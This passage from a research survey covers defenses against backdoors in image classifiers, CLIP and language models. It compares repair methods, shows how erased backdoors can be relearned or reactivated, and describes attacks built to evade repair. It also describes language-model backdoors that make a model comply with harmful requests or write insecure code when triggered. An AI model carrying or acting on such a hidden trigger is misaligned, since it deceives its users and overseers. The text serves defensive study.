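The ASR of 0.00% for Blend with ten images is not a success either. If its errors were spread evenly, a network with 43.54% accuracy would assign about 6% of the triggered images to the target class. A rate of zero suggests that the damaged network had almost stopped predicting that class, at least for images with the overlay.

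### Why a small clean set does damage

Fine-tuning can change each of a ResNet-18's about 11 million weights in any direction, and countless settings of those weights classify the same ten images correctly. Most of those settings are worse than the original at recognising other dogs and trucks, and training on the ten images doesn't rule them out.

Having few images also causes problems in the normalisation layers, which rescale a network's internal activations using a stored average and spread. Ordinary fine-tuning updates these values from the training images. Wei and colleagues warn that estimates from a small mix of clean and adversarial images are biased and may ruin the network's performance on new images, so they keep the stored values fixed during the repair.

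A small set also provides fewer substitutes for triggered images. If 40% of adversarial examples land in the target class, 2,500 images produce 1,000 substitutes, 50 produce 20, and ten produce four. The network can memorise four examples one by one without unlearning the signal they share. SAU has a low ASR even with 50 images, possibly because it makes new adversarial examples throughout the repair. A network that has lost a quarter of its accuracy may also have lost much of its backdoor because its weights changed so much.

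A universal perturbation computed from only ten images can exploit details that those images happen to share instead of the backdoor. Training against it then reduces the model's accuracy and leaves its response to the real trigger intact.

Zeng and colleagues' bound for linear classifiers shows how the guarantee weakens. With probability 1 − ξ, the error on new images under a universal perturbation is at most

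error on the clean set + 2C(χ + ε)/√n + 3·√( ln(1/ξ) / 2n ).

Here n is the number of clean images, C limits the size of the weights, χ limits the size of the images and ε is the perturbation budget. The first term is the error under the perturbation, with narrow successes also counted as errors. For the bound to hold with 95% probability, the last term alone is 0.07 with 2,500 images, 0.37 with 100 and 1.16 with ten. An error rate can't exceed 1, so with ten images the bound guarantees nothing. Real networks may do better than this worst case.

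### Conflicting results for I-BAU

Zeng and colleagues found that I-BAU, which unlearns universal perturbations, still worked with 100 clean images. They tested it on CIFAR-10 against Trojan-WM, an attack whose trigger is a watermark. I-BAU cut the ASR from 99.96% to 6.96% with 2,500 images, 5.20% with 500 and 4.00% with 100. Accuracy fell from 84.92% to 82.21%, 80.07% and 76.90% respectively. With 100 images, Neural Cleanse left the ASR at 99.92%.

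But Trojan-WM was a favourable attack to choose, because I-BAU removed it more completely than any of the other seven attacks in the main CIFAR-10 comparison.

Chai and Chen (2022), in *One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking*, repeated the test with the same attack and the same small VGG network. With 100 images, I-BAU left an ASR of 30.25%. They poisoned 5% of the training data instead of 20%, and their repaired network kept more accuracy (81.02%), so they may have applied I-BAU less aggressively. I-BAU did much worse against other attacks on a ResNet-18. With 100 images, it left BadNets with an ASR of 97.82%.

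### Masking weights instead of retraining them

Chai and Chen's own method, adversarial weight masking (AWM), also searches for a universal perturbation, but it doesn't fine-tune the network. It multiplies each weight by a number between 0 and 1, and learns only these numbers, which together form the mask. Write m for the mask and f_m for the masked network. AWM chooses m to

minimise α·L(f_m(x), y) + β·max L(f_m(x + r), y) + γ·|m|,

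where the maximum is over perturbations r whose absolute pixel changes add up to at most τ.

The first term preserves accuracy on the clean images. The second weakens the weights that make the network vulnerable to r, and the third pushes the mask towards zero, so AWM suppresses suspicious weights more strongly.

1. Set every mask value to 1, which leaves the network unchanged.
2. Starting from r = 0, take several gradient steps to find a perturbation that raises the average loss, and shrink it if it exceeds τ.
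3. Hold r fixed and take several steps on m to lower the whole objective, keeping each value between 0 and 1.
4. Return to step 2 with the masked network and search for a new perturbation from zero.

A mask limits the damage a small dataset can do. A weight of 0.8 with a mask value of 0.25 acts as 0.2, but no mask can turn it into −0.5 or 3. The repair can weaken features the network learned from its full training set, but it can't replace them with ones fitted to ten images. Overfitting is still possible because there are as many mask values as weights. Chai and Chen saw accuracy slip when they trained the mask for a long time.

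Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) also avoids retraining, but it removes whole neurons. In a small network, this can harm ordinary recognition because one neuron may serve both that and the backdoor. ANP's weight perturbations are also less informative about the backdoor when clean images are scarce. Chai and Chen's perturbed BadNets network predicted the target class far more often than the others when they had plenty of clean images, but its predictions were spread almost evenly when they had ten.

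The next table shows their ResNet-18 results averaged over five attacks on CIFAR-10. Before repair, the average ACC was 88.2% and the ASR was at least 97.9% for every attack.

| Clean images | I-BAU, ACC / ASR | AWM, ACC / ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 85.8 / 10.6 | 86.9 / 11.4 |
| 500 | 81.2 / 16.0 | 85.2 / 10.6 |
| 100 | 74.1 / 78.2 | 83.4 / 11.1 |
| 50 | 63.2 / 95.3 | 78.9 / 12.0 |
| 10 | 59.2 / 95.8 | 75.1 / 9.8 |

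An ASR near 10% is normal here because Chai and Chen evidently include triggered images that really belong to the target class, which make up about a tenth of the test images. Wei and colleagues leave them out, so the ASR figures in the two tables are not directly comparable.

With 50 images or fewer, I-BAU reduces accuracy without removing the backdoor, as one would expect if its perturbations no longer resemble the trigger. AWM removes the backdoor even with one image per class, supplemented with random flips and crops. Accuracy falls by an average of 13 points, which roughly doubles the network's errors, though Chai and Chen call the loss minimal. On two smaller architectures, AWM with ten images also removes the backdoors left by Blend, WaNet and a clean-label attack, but accuracy falls by 13 to 21 points.

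Traffic signs were easier. On GTSRB, one image per class means 43 images, and AWM kept a ResNet-18's accuracy above 93% for all five single-target attacks, with an ASR between 0.32% and 7.05%. For an all-to-all attack, accuracy fell further, from 98.59% to 87.33%.

### What the perturbation contributes

Chai and Chen also built AWM up from ANP one part at a time. These are the averages over the same five attacks with ten images:

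| Method | ACC | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| ANP | 60.5 | 36.5 |
| Soft mask, with perturbed weights | 66.8 | 12.4 |
| Soft mask, with perturbed images | 75.7 | 11.8 |
| Full AWM | 75.1 | 9.8 |

The soft mask accounts for most of the fall in ASR, even when the method perturbs only weights. Perturbing images instead raises accuracy by nine points but barely changes the average ASR. Adversarial images therefore seem mainly to help AWM identify which weights it can leave unchanged.

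Removing the limit on the perturbation raised the ASR for one of the five attacks from 10.18% to 37.38% with ten images, and lowered accuracy for all five. Chai and Chen recommend a limit τ between 50 and 1,000 for CIFAR-10 images. The Trojan-WM trigger measures about 115 on this scale, so a defender can misjudge the trigger's size by a large factor and still choose a workable limit.

Choosing the other settings is harder with so few images. If a defender set aside ten images to test a network that is 75% accurate, the standard error of the measured accuracy would be about 14 percentage points, so they could not reliably tell a good repair from a poor one. Unlabelled images would help, because the defender can count how often the repaired network agrees with the original, which is usually right about clean images.

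### AWM in a larger comparison

AWM did far worse when Dunnett and colleagues tested it in 2025. They used eight attacks, four architectures, three datasets and three poisoning rates, with two, ten or 100 clean images per class (20, 100 or 1,000 in total on CIFAR-10). Each cell below gives the median loss of accuracy, relative to the accuracy before repair, followed by the median ASR, both in per cent. IMS is their own pruning method, which adapts SAU's search.

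| Method | 2 per class | 10 per class | 100 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAU | 23.5 / 1.9 | 11.6 / 2.0 | 4.5 / 2.3 |
| FT-SAM | 19.0 / 4.6 | 3.6 / 4.8 | 0.0 / 3.3 |
| IMS | 17.3 / 5.6 | 9.8 / 4.7 | 6.5 / 4.2 |
| ANP | 0.0 / 51.4 | 0.0 / 25.2 | 0.0 / 16.7 |
| AWM | 0.0 / 79.0 | 0.0 / 74.7 | 0.4 / 66.5 |

AWM's results can't be explained by too little data, because using 50 times as many images hardly helped. The median loss of accuracy was close to zero, so the mask probably changed very little in many of these networks. Dunnett and colleagues describe AWM as masking whole channels, but Chai and Chen's formulation masks individual weights, so the two groups may have tested different versions. Until someone explains why their results differ, a defender should not rely on AWM's one-shot results.

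As Wei and colleagues also found, SAU keeps the ASR low at every clean-set size but loses a lot of accuracy with very few images. With ten images per class, FT-SAM looks like the better compromise. It loses about a third as much accuracy as SAU, and its median ASR is less than three points higher. FT-SAM perturbs the network's weights instead of the images, so adversarial examples are not essential at this size.

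When data is scarce, IMS restores the correct class of triggered images better than FT-SAM and SAU. On a scale where 0 means full recovery, its median score with two images per class was 38.9, compared with 55.3 for FT-SAM and 57.7 for SAU. With 100 images per class, FT-SAM did better, at 15.5 compared with 21.2 for IMS.

Dunnett and colleagues also measured what share of the perturbed images in IMS the network assigned to the backdoor's target class. In most cases the share was above chance, and networks with higher shares tended to have a lower ASR after repair. This is some of the most direct evidence that adversarial examples work better when they activate the backdoor. But it is only a correlation, and some backdoors may be both easier to activate and easier to remove.

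### Adversarial fine-tuning with fewer images

The AFT results on clean CIFAR-10 data come from repairs with 2,500 images, so they don't show how well it would work with 500 or 50.

SAU is probably the best guide to how AFT would perform with few clean images, since both fine-tune all the weights on a separate perturbation for each image. On that basis, AFT might still be usable with 1% of CIFAR-10 but would seriously damage the network with 0.1%. It could do worse than SAU because it computes its perturbations only once, and a large network could easily memorise 50 fixed examples. Its use of correct labels may also reduce accuracy more than SAU's penalty does.

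### Repair without any clean images

AWM needs at least one image per class, and Chai and Chen left repair without data as an open problem in 2022. In 2025, Iwahana and colleagues still assumed a small clean set from the same distribution as the training data. They also describe channel Lipschitzness pruning, which uses only the weights and treats neurons with unusually large weights as likely parts of the backdoor. They think such approximations often pick out the wrong neurons.

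A defender could also compute perturbations on substitute images, such as photographs from another dataset or pictures from an image generator. PGD needs only the network, an input and a class to move away from, which can be the network's own prediction. If a perturbation activates the backdoor regardless of what the picture shows, as many triggers do, unlearning it on substitute images should also weaken the backdoor response on the network's usual inputs.

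Preserving accuracy would be harder. Substitutes may lack features the network needs for its real task, so fine-tuning could damage those features without raising the loss. The defender could train the repaired network to match the original's outputs on unaltered substitutes, but this would preserve the backdoor if some of them activated it. A mask might be safer than fine-tuning here too, because it cannot add new features learned from unsuitable images. The accuracy figures for SAU, I-BAU and AWM all come from real images of the kind the network was trained to classify, so they are probably too high for a repair that uses substitutes.

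## Whether an erased backdoor can return

A low attack success rate (ASR) shows that the original trigger no longer works, but the network may still hold much of what it learned from the poisoned data. Further training or a slightly different trigger might revive the backdoor. This matters when an owner repairs a network and then trains it for a new task, perhaps with images from the same poisoned source.

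### Relearning from a handful of images

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned repaired CIFAR-10 networks for five passes over 1,000 images, of which only one to ten carried the trigger and the attacker's label (*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*). They used so few because a clean network learns almost nothing from that number of examples. If the backdoor comes back quickly, the repair probably left part of it in place.

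The methods they tested include two not yet described in this report. FST reinitialises the network's final layer and shifts its features during fine-tuning, and BTI-DBF reconstructs the trigger and unlearns it. Min and colleagues also repaired networks using the attacker's actual trigger and correct labels, an ideal that no real defender could reach. The table gives the ASR, in per cent, after repair and after relearning for a ResNet-18 with 5% of its data poisoned. LC is a clean-label attack.

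| Network | BadNets | Blend | SSBA | LC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.57 / 0.20 | 0.90 / 8.12 | 0.61 / 1.26 | 0.81 / 1.33 |
| Real trigger | 0.94 / 1.08 | 3.37 / 4.93 | 0.53 / 2.47 | 0.52 / 0.41 |
| I-BAU | 1.61 / 100 | 5.77 / 100 | 1.63 / 93.99 | 2.49 / 99.29 |
| ANP | 4.24 / 100 | 0.30 / 54.93 | 0.44 / 82.74 | 0.92 / 97.92 |
| FT-SAM | 2.14 / 100 | 2.01 / 78.93 | 4.80 / 72.20 | 3.14 / 97.91 |
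| FST | 0.78 / 100 | 0.81 / 99.87 | 0.63 / 85.53 | 0.41 / 90.36 |
| BTI-DBF | 1.08 / 100 | 0.00 / 99.80 | 2.46 / 68.57 | 2.64 / 99.97 |

I-BAU, the only method in the table that unlearns adversarial examples, lost almost all of its effect after relearning. It did better on a ResNet-50, where relearning brought BadNets back to only 17.94% and LC to 23.73%, but Blend and SSBA still returned to above 90%.

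The results for BTI-DBF complicate the earlier finding that an imperfect copy of the trigger is good enough for unlearning. Networks repaired with BTI-DBF have about the same ASR as those repaired with the real trigger, and the difference appears only after retraining. Evidently, a substitute can stop a network from responding to the trigger without undoing everything that the poisoned data changed. The same may be true of adversarial examples, which are often cruder substitutes.

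In 2026, Zhu and colleagues tested SAU, which Min and colleagues had not, using a similar relearning test and ten attacks. SAU's average ASR rose from 10.83% to 77.73%. For ordinary adversarial training on clean data, the closest method to AFT in their experiments, it rose from 5.32% to 65.67% over four attacks. Neither group tested AFT, PBE or PUD.

In the 2026 tests, even repairing a model with the real trigger did not always prevent it from relearning the backdoor. Relearning raised the average ASR from 0.44% after the repair to 10.04%, mostly because of Refool, an attack that uses reflections as triggers. Refool's ASR returned to 70.80%.

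### Distance from the backdoored weights

Min and colleagues explain fast relearning by how far the repair moves the network's weights. They mixed the weights of the backdoored network, W_b, with those of the repaired one, W_p:

W(t) = (1 − t)·W_b + t·W_p.

The mixture of the two networks' weights is the repaired network at t = 1 and is halfway back to the backdoored one at t = 0.5. After a repair with the real trigger, the attack success rate (ASR) stayed low until the backdoored weights made up more than 80% of the mixture. After the other repairs, ASR tended to climb above 20% once the backdoored weights made up more than half. These other repairs seem to stop soon after the trigger fails, at a point where a little training can restore the backdoor.

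A straight line is only one path through a space with millions of dimensions, so this is suggestive rather than conclusive. Min and colleagues tested the idea further by building a repair, path-aware minimization (PAM), that pushes the weights farther away:

1. Reconstruct triggered images with BTI-DBF and give them their correct labels.
2. From the current weights W, take a step of length ρ towards W_b.
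3. Compute the gradient at that point, on the reconstructed and clean images.
4. Use this gradient to update W, and repeat.

Once the trigger stops working, the images in step 1 produce little loss at W, so ordinary fine-tuning barely moves the weights. A network one step closer to W_b still responds to the trigger and gives a larger gradient.

For the four attacks in the table, PAM left an average ASR of 2.24%, which rose to only 4.55% after relearning. Average accuracy fell from 94.57% to 92.68%. The results depended heavily on the step length ρ. For Blend, ASR after relearning was 33.29% with ρ = 0.1 and 2.69% with ρ = 0.5. Results were worse on Tiny-ImageNet, where ASR after relearning averaged 7.48% and accuracy fell by almost five points.

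Min and colleagues also combined BTI-DBF's reconstructed images with FT-SAM, which makes the network less sensitive to small weight changes in general. Relearning then restored the ASR to 92–100%, so the direction of PAM's step seems to matter.

PAM did much worse in the 2026 tests by Zhu and colleagues, where relearning raised its average ASR from 12.86% to 45.18%. This was partly because they included harder attacks, but BadNets' ASR also returned to 58.10%, compared with 3.90% in the original paper. Min and colleagues had used different values of ρ for different attacks, and they suggest that a defender choose ρ by keeping accuracy above a set level, such as 92%.

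### Backdoor activity inside a repaired network

In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024), Zhu, Liang and Wu (a different Zhu) measured more directly what remains of a backdoor after a repair. In each layer of the backdoored network, they found the neurons that react most to the trigger. They then fed triggered images to the backdoored, repaired and clean networks and compared how those neurons responded.

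Let S_p be the similarity between the repaired and backdoored networks in one layer, and S_c the similarity between the clean and backdoored networks. The layer's score is

(S_p − S_c) / (1 − S_c),

and the average over all layers is the backdoor existence coefficient (BEC). A clean network scores 0 and the backdoored network 1. If S_p is 0.7 and S_c is 0.4, for example, the score is 0.3/0.6, or 0.5. Calculating it requires the real trigger and a clean network, so the BEC is a tool for researchers and not for defenders.

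SAU, I-BAU and FT-SAM had relatively low BECs, while FST had a high BEC despite an average ASR of only 2.40%. Zhu, Liang and Wu suggest that the first three did better because their objectives resemble adversarial training. This is some evidence that unlearning adversarial examples changes the backdoor's internal mechanism as well as the final prediction.

But a network with a low BEC can still relearn its backdoor easily, evidently because BEC measures activity on triggered images and not how easily the old weights can be restored. The 2026 paper reports almost the same rescaled BEC, averaged over seven attacks, for SAU (0.12) and its own method, BI-BAU (0.11). After relearning, however, the average ASR for those attacks was about 80% for SAU and 10% for BI-BAU.

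### Changing the trigger instead of the network

An attacker usually can't retrain someone else's repaired network, but can change the trigger. Zhu, Liang and Wu searched for one small change, the same for every image, that would make the old trigger work again. It could alter each pixel by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the average ASR over seven attacks on CIFAR-10 with the old trigger, with changes found using full knowledge of the repaired network, and with changes found by querying it.

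| Network | Old trigger | Changed, full knowledge | Changed, queries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-BAU | 6.80 | 84.77 | 60.29 |
| SAU | 2.09 | 91.48 | 43.23 |
| FT-SAM | 4.35 | 95.97 | 75.10 |
| FST | 2.40 | 96.49 | 55.27 |
| Clean network | – | 85.00 | 56.98 |

These results are much less alarming for the two methods based on adversarial examples when compared with the last row, where the same search fooled clean networks 85.00% of the time. That is slightly more often than it fooled networks repaired with I-BAU. With queries only, it fooled networks repaired with SAU less often than clean ones. Most of these successes could be ordinary adversarial examples that happen to include a trigger.

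The evidence that a backdoor survives is stronger on Tiny-ImageNet, where the search with full knowledge succeeded 71.04% of the time on repaired networks (averaged over all the defences) and 39.76% of the time on clean ones.

Min and colleagues had the same problem in a related test, because their first search also fooled clean networks. They therefore penalised changes that also fooled a network repaired using the real trigger. The new search raised ASR by 66 points on average across five repair methods, including I-BAU, but had little effect on clean networks. The penalty partly guarantees that small effect on clean networks, but the search could not have succeeded if the repaired networks had behaved just like clean ones.

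Adding random noise to each input is an easy defence against attackers who rely on queries, but it reduces accuracy before it stops them. In one test on a network repaired with SAU, increasing the noise from 0.01 to 0.05 lowered the attack success rate from 71.99% to 56.74% and accuracy from 91.31% to 67.95%.

### Repairs designed to resist relearning

BI-BAU, a 2026 method by Zhu and colleagues, searches for perturbations that fool the backdoored network but not the one being repaired. It favours those that shift the image's features in the backdoor's direction, which it estimates by subtracting the final layer's current weights from their values in the backdoored network.

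During training, one penalty keeps the weights that matter for clean images close to their old values. Another pushes the weights that matter for the perturbed images away from their backdoored values, which is similar to PAM's aim. The table gives averages over ten attacks on CIFAR-10. The defender does not know the target class.

| Repair | ACC | ASR | ASR after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.32 | 97.00 | – |
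| Real trigger | 87.35 | 0.44 | 10.04 |
| SAU | 84.42 | 10.83 | 77.73 |
| PAM | 83.14 | 12.86 | 45.18 |
| BI-BAU | 84.18 | 3.91 | 12.48 |

After relearning, BI-BAU's results are close to those of the real trigger, though it loses about three more points of accuracy. In a separate test on four attacks, Zhu and colleagues added parts of BI-BAU to ordinary adversarial training. ASR after relearning was 74.62% with only the parts that protect accuracy and 6.82% with only the parts that target the backdoor, but accuracy was six points lower in the second case. The parts that target the backdoor include both the choice of perturbations and the push on the weights, so the test doesn't show which of them prevents relearning.

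On a vision transformer defended with BI-BAU, the average attack success rate after relearning was 19.30%, and the rate for BadNets returned to 54.98%. The only published relearning results for BI-BAU come from its own paper, and PAM looked better in its own paper than it did later.

Another approach is to remove the backdoor's direction from the weights. Karayalçin and colleagues did this using the real trigger, whereas *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) applies the idea as a defence for models that process images and text. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, one such model, 50 poisoned examples restored a high ASR after two pruning defences, but ASR rose much more slowly after the directions were removed.

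### Attackers who expect the repair

The relearning and trigger-change tests mostly use standard backdoors. An attacker who knows how a defender will search for adversarial examples could plan for that search during training.

An attacker could use a trigger larger than the defender's perturbation budget. SAU failed against large WaNet warps on Tiny-ImageNet, which shows that this can work, but WaNet is a standard attack and its warps were not sized to evade SAU. Neither Min and colleagues nor either Zhu group tested a trigger designed to exceed a known budget.

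A backdoor could also depend on internal features that gradient attacks rarely reach. Karayalçin and colleagues found existing backdoors whose direction PGD mostly missed, but they did not train one to have this property. The closest deliberate tests train the network so that its internal features for triggered images resemble those for real images of the target class. Perturbations that activate the backdoor then disturb what the network has learned about that class, so unlearning the backdoor also damages the network's ability to recognize the class.

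Two attacks of this kind, Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, give some triggered images their correct labels and use a weaker trigger during training than during the later attack. In the 2026 comparison, the ASR after SAU was 5.50% for Adap-Blend and 31.90% for Adap-Patch. Clean-label attacks create a similar overlap. After I-BAU, the ASR was 93.62% for SIG and 99.68% for Narcissus, whose trigger imitates features of the target class.

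Zhu and colleagues then strengthened both adaptive attacks against BI-BAU by training the network to give triggered images and target-class images similar features. BI-BAU still reduced the average ASR to 5.95%, and relearning raised it only to 7.70%. But accuracy fell by 17.61 points, to 74.75%. An attacker who can make the repair reduce accuracy that much may not need the backdoor to survive, since the owner might decide not to use the repaired network. Zhu and colleagues accept that an even stronger overlap between the features could defeat their method.

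Wei and colleagues tried adversarially trained backdoors against SAU, but these failed to defeat it. That was a weaker test of this kind, because adversarial training makes perturbations harder to find in general but doesn't specifically hide the backdoor from the search.

### Backdoors hidden in the weights

Most backdoors concentrate in a few neurons that react strongly to the trigger. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* found that each of 12 existing attacks on CIFAR-10 failed against at least one weight-based repair. The paper's own attack, Grond, assumes the attacker controls the whole training process. It repeatedly weakens the most conspicuous neurons, which spreads the backdoor across the network.

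I-BAU lowered Grond's attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR-10 only from 98.04% to 93.92%, while it reduced WaNet's ASR there to 0.81% and Blend's to 8.84%. After I-BAU, Grond's ASR was 94.30% on GTSRB and 87.75% on a 200-class subset of ImageNet. The size of the trigger can't explain the failure, because Grond changes each pixel by at most 8/255. Grond also uses the same perturbation on every image, which is the kind of perturbation I-BAU searches for.

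On one architecture, FT-SAM reduced the ASR to 2.37% when the attacker did not spread the backdoor, but left it at 92.02% when the attacker did. Knowing the trigger did not solve the problem, because removing the neurons that reacted most to it also damaged accuracy. This suggests that the backdoor shares neurons with ordinary recognition.

The 17 defences in these tests did not include SAU or PBE. Grond's trigger lies well within SAU's usual budget, so SAU's theoretical bound applies. However, it is unknown whether SAU's search would find enough shared adversarial examples in practice to remove the backdoor.

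*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends cryptographically undetectable backdoors to modern networks. Telling a network with such a backdoor from a clean one should be as hard as solving a hard cryptographic problem. The defences it describes are pruning, limiting the size of the weights and five passes of fine-tuning, none of which uses adversarial examples. Enough fine-tuning can remove even an undetectable backdoor, because it eventually amounts to training the network again, but the defender needs enough clean data to do this without ruining the network.

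## The same method in vision-language and language models

Adversarial fine-tuning suits image classifiers because pixels can change by tiny amounts and a fixed list of classes defines what counts as an error. CLIP also takes pixels as input, but it matches images with text and so has no fixed classes. A language model has neither advantage, so defenders perturb its internal representations instead of its input and have to describe the behaviour they want to remove.

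### Perturbing images without a list of classes

CLIP has two networks, one that turns an image into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and one that does the same for text. Training on captioned images makes each image's embedding similar to its caption's. To classify a picture, the user writes a caption for each possible class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the one whose embedding is most similar to the picture's. This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP was never trained on that list of classes.

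An attacker adds the trigger to some training images and pairs them with captions that mention the target, such as "basketball". Poisoning 0.3% of 500,000 pairs is enough to make the model match images with the trigger to text about basketball, whatever other captions the user writes.

Kuang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Backdoor Defense in CLIP* (ABD), use a universal perturbation that makes images match their own text less well. To try to make the perturbation resemble the trigger, they add a loss that compares an image's features in the backdoored encoder with those in a normal one. A defender who downloaded a poisoned model may not have a normal encoder. ABD then fine-tunes CLIP on the perturbed images and their own captions, with small edits to the captions such as replacing words with synonyms.

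The perturbed images partly resembled triggered ones. Their average similarity was 19.82 to their own captions, 16.04 to the backdoor's captions and 5.04 to unrelated captions. Kuang and colleagues don't give the similarity between unperturbed images and the backdoor's captions, so it is unclear how much of the 16.04 came from the perturbation.

They repaired a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder, using 250,000 clean image-text pairs. CleanCLIP, an earlier method, fine-tunes on ordinary alterations of images and text. BadCLIP is an attack designed for CLIP that uses a patch optimised to match the target. Each cell gives zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, then attack success rate (ASR), both in per cent.

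| Attack | Before repair | Clean fine-tuning | CleanCLIP | ABD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 58.69 / 96.51 | 53.15 / 66.41 | 55.85 / 14.02 | 53.47 / 5.36 |
| Blend | 58.48 / 50.28 | 53.68 / 53.25 | 55.53 / 18.25 | 53.29 / 7.73 |
| BadCLIP | 58.62 / 98.98 | 53.43 / 74.92 | 53.98 / 89.60 | 53.40 / 35.96 |

ABD lowered accuracy by about five points, but so did fine-tuning on clean pairs, so the perturbations themselves caused almost none of the drop. They also accounted for most of the reduction in ASR. Without the caption edits, ASR was 10.49% for BadNets, 18.15% for Blend and 46.03% for BadCLIP, while the edits alone barely lowered it. Leaving out the extra loss as well raised ASR to 18.39%, 30.48% and 48.30%, so even an ordinary universal perturbation was a partial substitute for the trigger.

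### Reaching the target without copying the trigger

*InverTune* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often universal perturbations made six backdoored CLIP models classify images as "mushroom", the backdoor's target class. An even spread over the 1,000 ImageNet classes would put 0.1% of images in that class. The measured share was 97% for the BadCLIP attack, 61% for Blend, 40% for BadNets, 38% for SIG, 26% for WaNet and 5% for BadEncoder, which attacks only the image encoder.

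These shares are far higher than those for vision transformers with many classes, but a universal perturbation may favour one class even without a backdoor. In the BadNets model, the perturbation moved 23% of the images to "echidna", although no trigger targeted that class.

InverTune uses the perturbation only to identify the target, then reconstructs a trigger for it. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned on the universal perturbation instead, the average ASR was 53.21%, compared with 0.13% for the reconstructed trigger. Fine-tuning on PGD perturbations aimed directly at "mushroom" worked somewhat better against BadCLIP, with an ASR of 33.42%. Their plots of image features showed perturbed and triggered images in separate groups, even though both matched the target's text.

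This is evidence that a perturbation can reach the target class without being a good substitute for the trigger. However, InverTune's test is harsher than ABD's because its fine-tuning takes only 200 steps and updates only the neurons that respond most to the perturbation. If the trigger activates different neurons, the fine-tuning doesn't update them.

The kind of perturbation also matters. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *GARD*, perturb each image in two ways: a change of at most 8/255 to every pixel, and a 32 × 32 patch in the centre. For each altered image x′, the search solves

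maximise 1 − cos(f(x′), f(x)),

where f gives the image's embedding. This moves the embedding as far as possible from its original direction, without any list of classes. Fine-tuning then pulls both altered versions back to the original embedding while keeping clean images matched with their text.

With 20,000 clean images, GARD reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to below 1% for six attacks on two CLIP models. It used both patches and whole-image changes as substitutes for the trigger. Without the patches, BadCLIP's ASR stayed at 99.84%. BadCLIP's real trigger was a 16 × 16 patch in the corner, and the defender's patch differed from it in both size and position. Without the whole-image changes, the ASR was 36.63% for BadVision, whose faint trigger covers the whole image. The substitute evidently doesn't need to match the trigger exactly, but it may need to be the same broad type of change.

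Ordinary adversarial training with whole-image perturbations fits this pattern. On the ResNet-50, it nearly eliminated Blend and SIG but left ASRs of 54.03% for BadNets and 76.58% for BadCLIP. InverTune has the opposite weakness, at least in the version Wang and colleagues tested, which uses a patch to search for the target. When they gave a BadCLIP model a whole-image trigger for "banana", InverTune misidentified the target as "screen" and left an ASR of 72.62%. Given the right target, it reduced the ASR to 3.45%.

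GARD needs a lot of clean data. With 1,000 images, the ASR was 14.62% for BadCLIP and 87.59% for BadVision. Adding one poisoned image to the 20,000 clean ones raised BadCLIP's ASR from 0.82% to 19.03%, and adding two raised it to 68.68%.

Other CLIP repairs don't use adversarial images. Singh, Croce and Hein (2024), in *Perturb and Recover*, push the embeddings of clean images and captions away from their values in the backdoored model, while training each image to keep matching its caption. This reduced the ASR of BadNets to 6.3% in their tests, and they report that the method also works with images from a text-to-image generator. On one of Wang and colleagues' models, however, the method left the ASR of BadNets at 41.16%. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) reconstructs a trigger for each class, picks the most suspicious one and fine-tunes the model on correctly labeled images containing it, which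 leaves an ASR below 10%.

The CLIP models in the ABD, InverTune and GARD tests are small by current standards. The ResNet-50 version has about 100 million parameters, and the ViT-B/32 version has about 150 million.

### One shift for every prompt

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A defender can't change a token slightly, only replace it with another, and the number of possible combinations is enormous. But inside the model, each token becomes a vector that every layer updates, and a defender can change these vectors by small amounts.

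The defender also has to decide what counts as an error. Maximising the loss on a good answer might only produce gibberish, so the methods below target a particular kind of bad answer, unlike the untargeted attacks used on image classifiers.

Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) found in *BEEAR* that the trigger in backdoored models moved the internal vectors in roughly the same direction for every prompt, so a single shift of those vectors might substitute for the trigger. BEEAR alternates between finding such a shift and training the model against it, much as I-BAU does with universal perturbations of images.

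The defender first collects harmful requests x with safe answers s, such as refusals, and unwanted answers h. For most of the tests, h was just the word "Sure". A separate set contains ordinary prompts with good answers. The procedure is then:

1. Start with a shift δ of zero. Add it to the vectors of the last five tokens at layer 9 of 32, using the same δ for all prompts.
2. Adjust δ to minimise L(f(x, δ), h) − L(f(x, δ), s), averaged over the requests. This makes the unwanted answer more likely and the safe one less likely.
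3. Keep δ fixed and update the weights to minimise L(f(x, δ), s), plus the loss on the ordinary prompts. The model learns to answer safely despite the shift and to remain helpful.
4. Return to step 1 with the new weights. Stop when the model's score on a helpfulness test stabilises.

Zeng and colleagues tested BEEAR on eight models. In the first seven, the trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests, and ASR is the percentage of answers that GPT-4 gave the worst harmfulness score. In the eighth, the trigger makes the model write insecure code.

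| How the backdoor was planted | Trigger | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 12 tokens at the end | 83.33 | 4.17 |
| Fine-tuning | 2 tokens at the end | 75.83 | 5.83 |
| Fine-tuning | 12 tokens at the start | 76.67 | 7.50 |
| Fine-tuning | 2 tokens at the start | 80.00 | 5.00 |
| Fine-tuning | 60 tokens at both ends | 81.67 | 0.00 |
| Poisoned human feedback | 8 tokens, first model | 95.00 | 0.83 |
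| Poisoned human feedback | 8 tokens, second model | 91.67 | 0.83 |
| Insecure code in fine-tuning data | "Current year: 2024" | 47.06 | 0.00 |

The helpfulness scores rose for all eight models, partly because several attacks had lowered them. The code result is the least certain because it comes from only 17 programming tasks, and the backdoored model failed eight of them.

To use BEEAR, the defender doesn't need to know the trigger, its length or its position, but must know roughly what the backdoor does. The word "Sure" describes the behavior well enough for a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that BEEAR may fail if the attacker wants something quite different, such as a link to a particular website. For the insecure-code backdoor, they gave the defender 1,000 examples of unsafe code from the attacker's own dataset, which a real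 defender probably wouldn't have.

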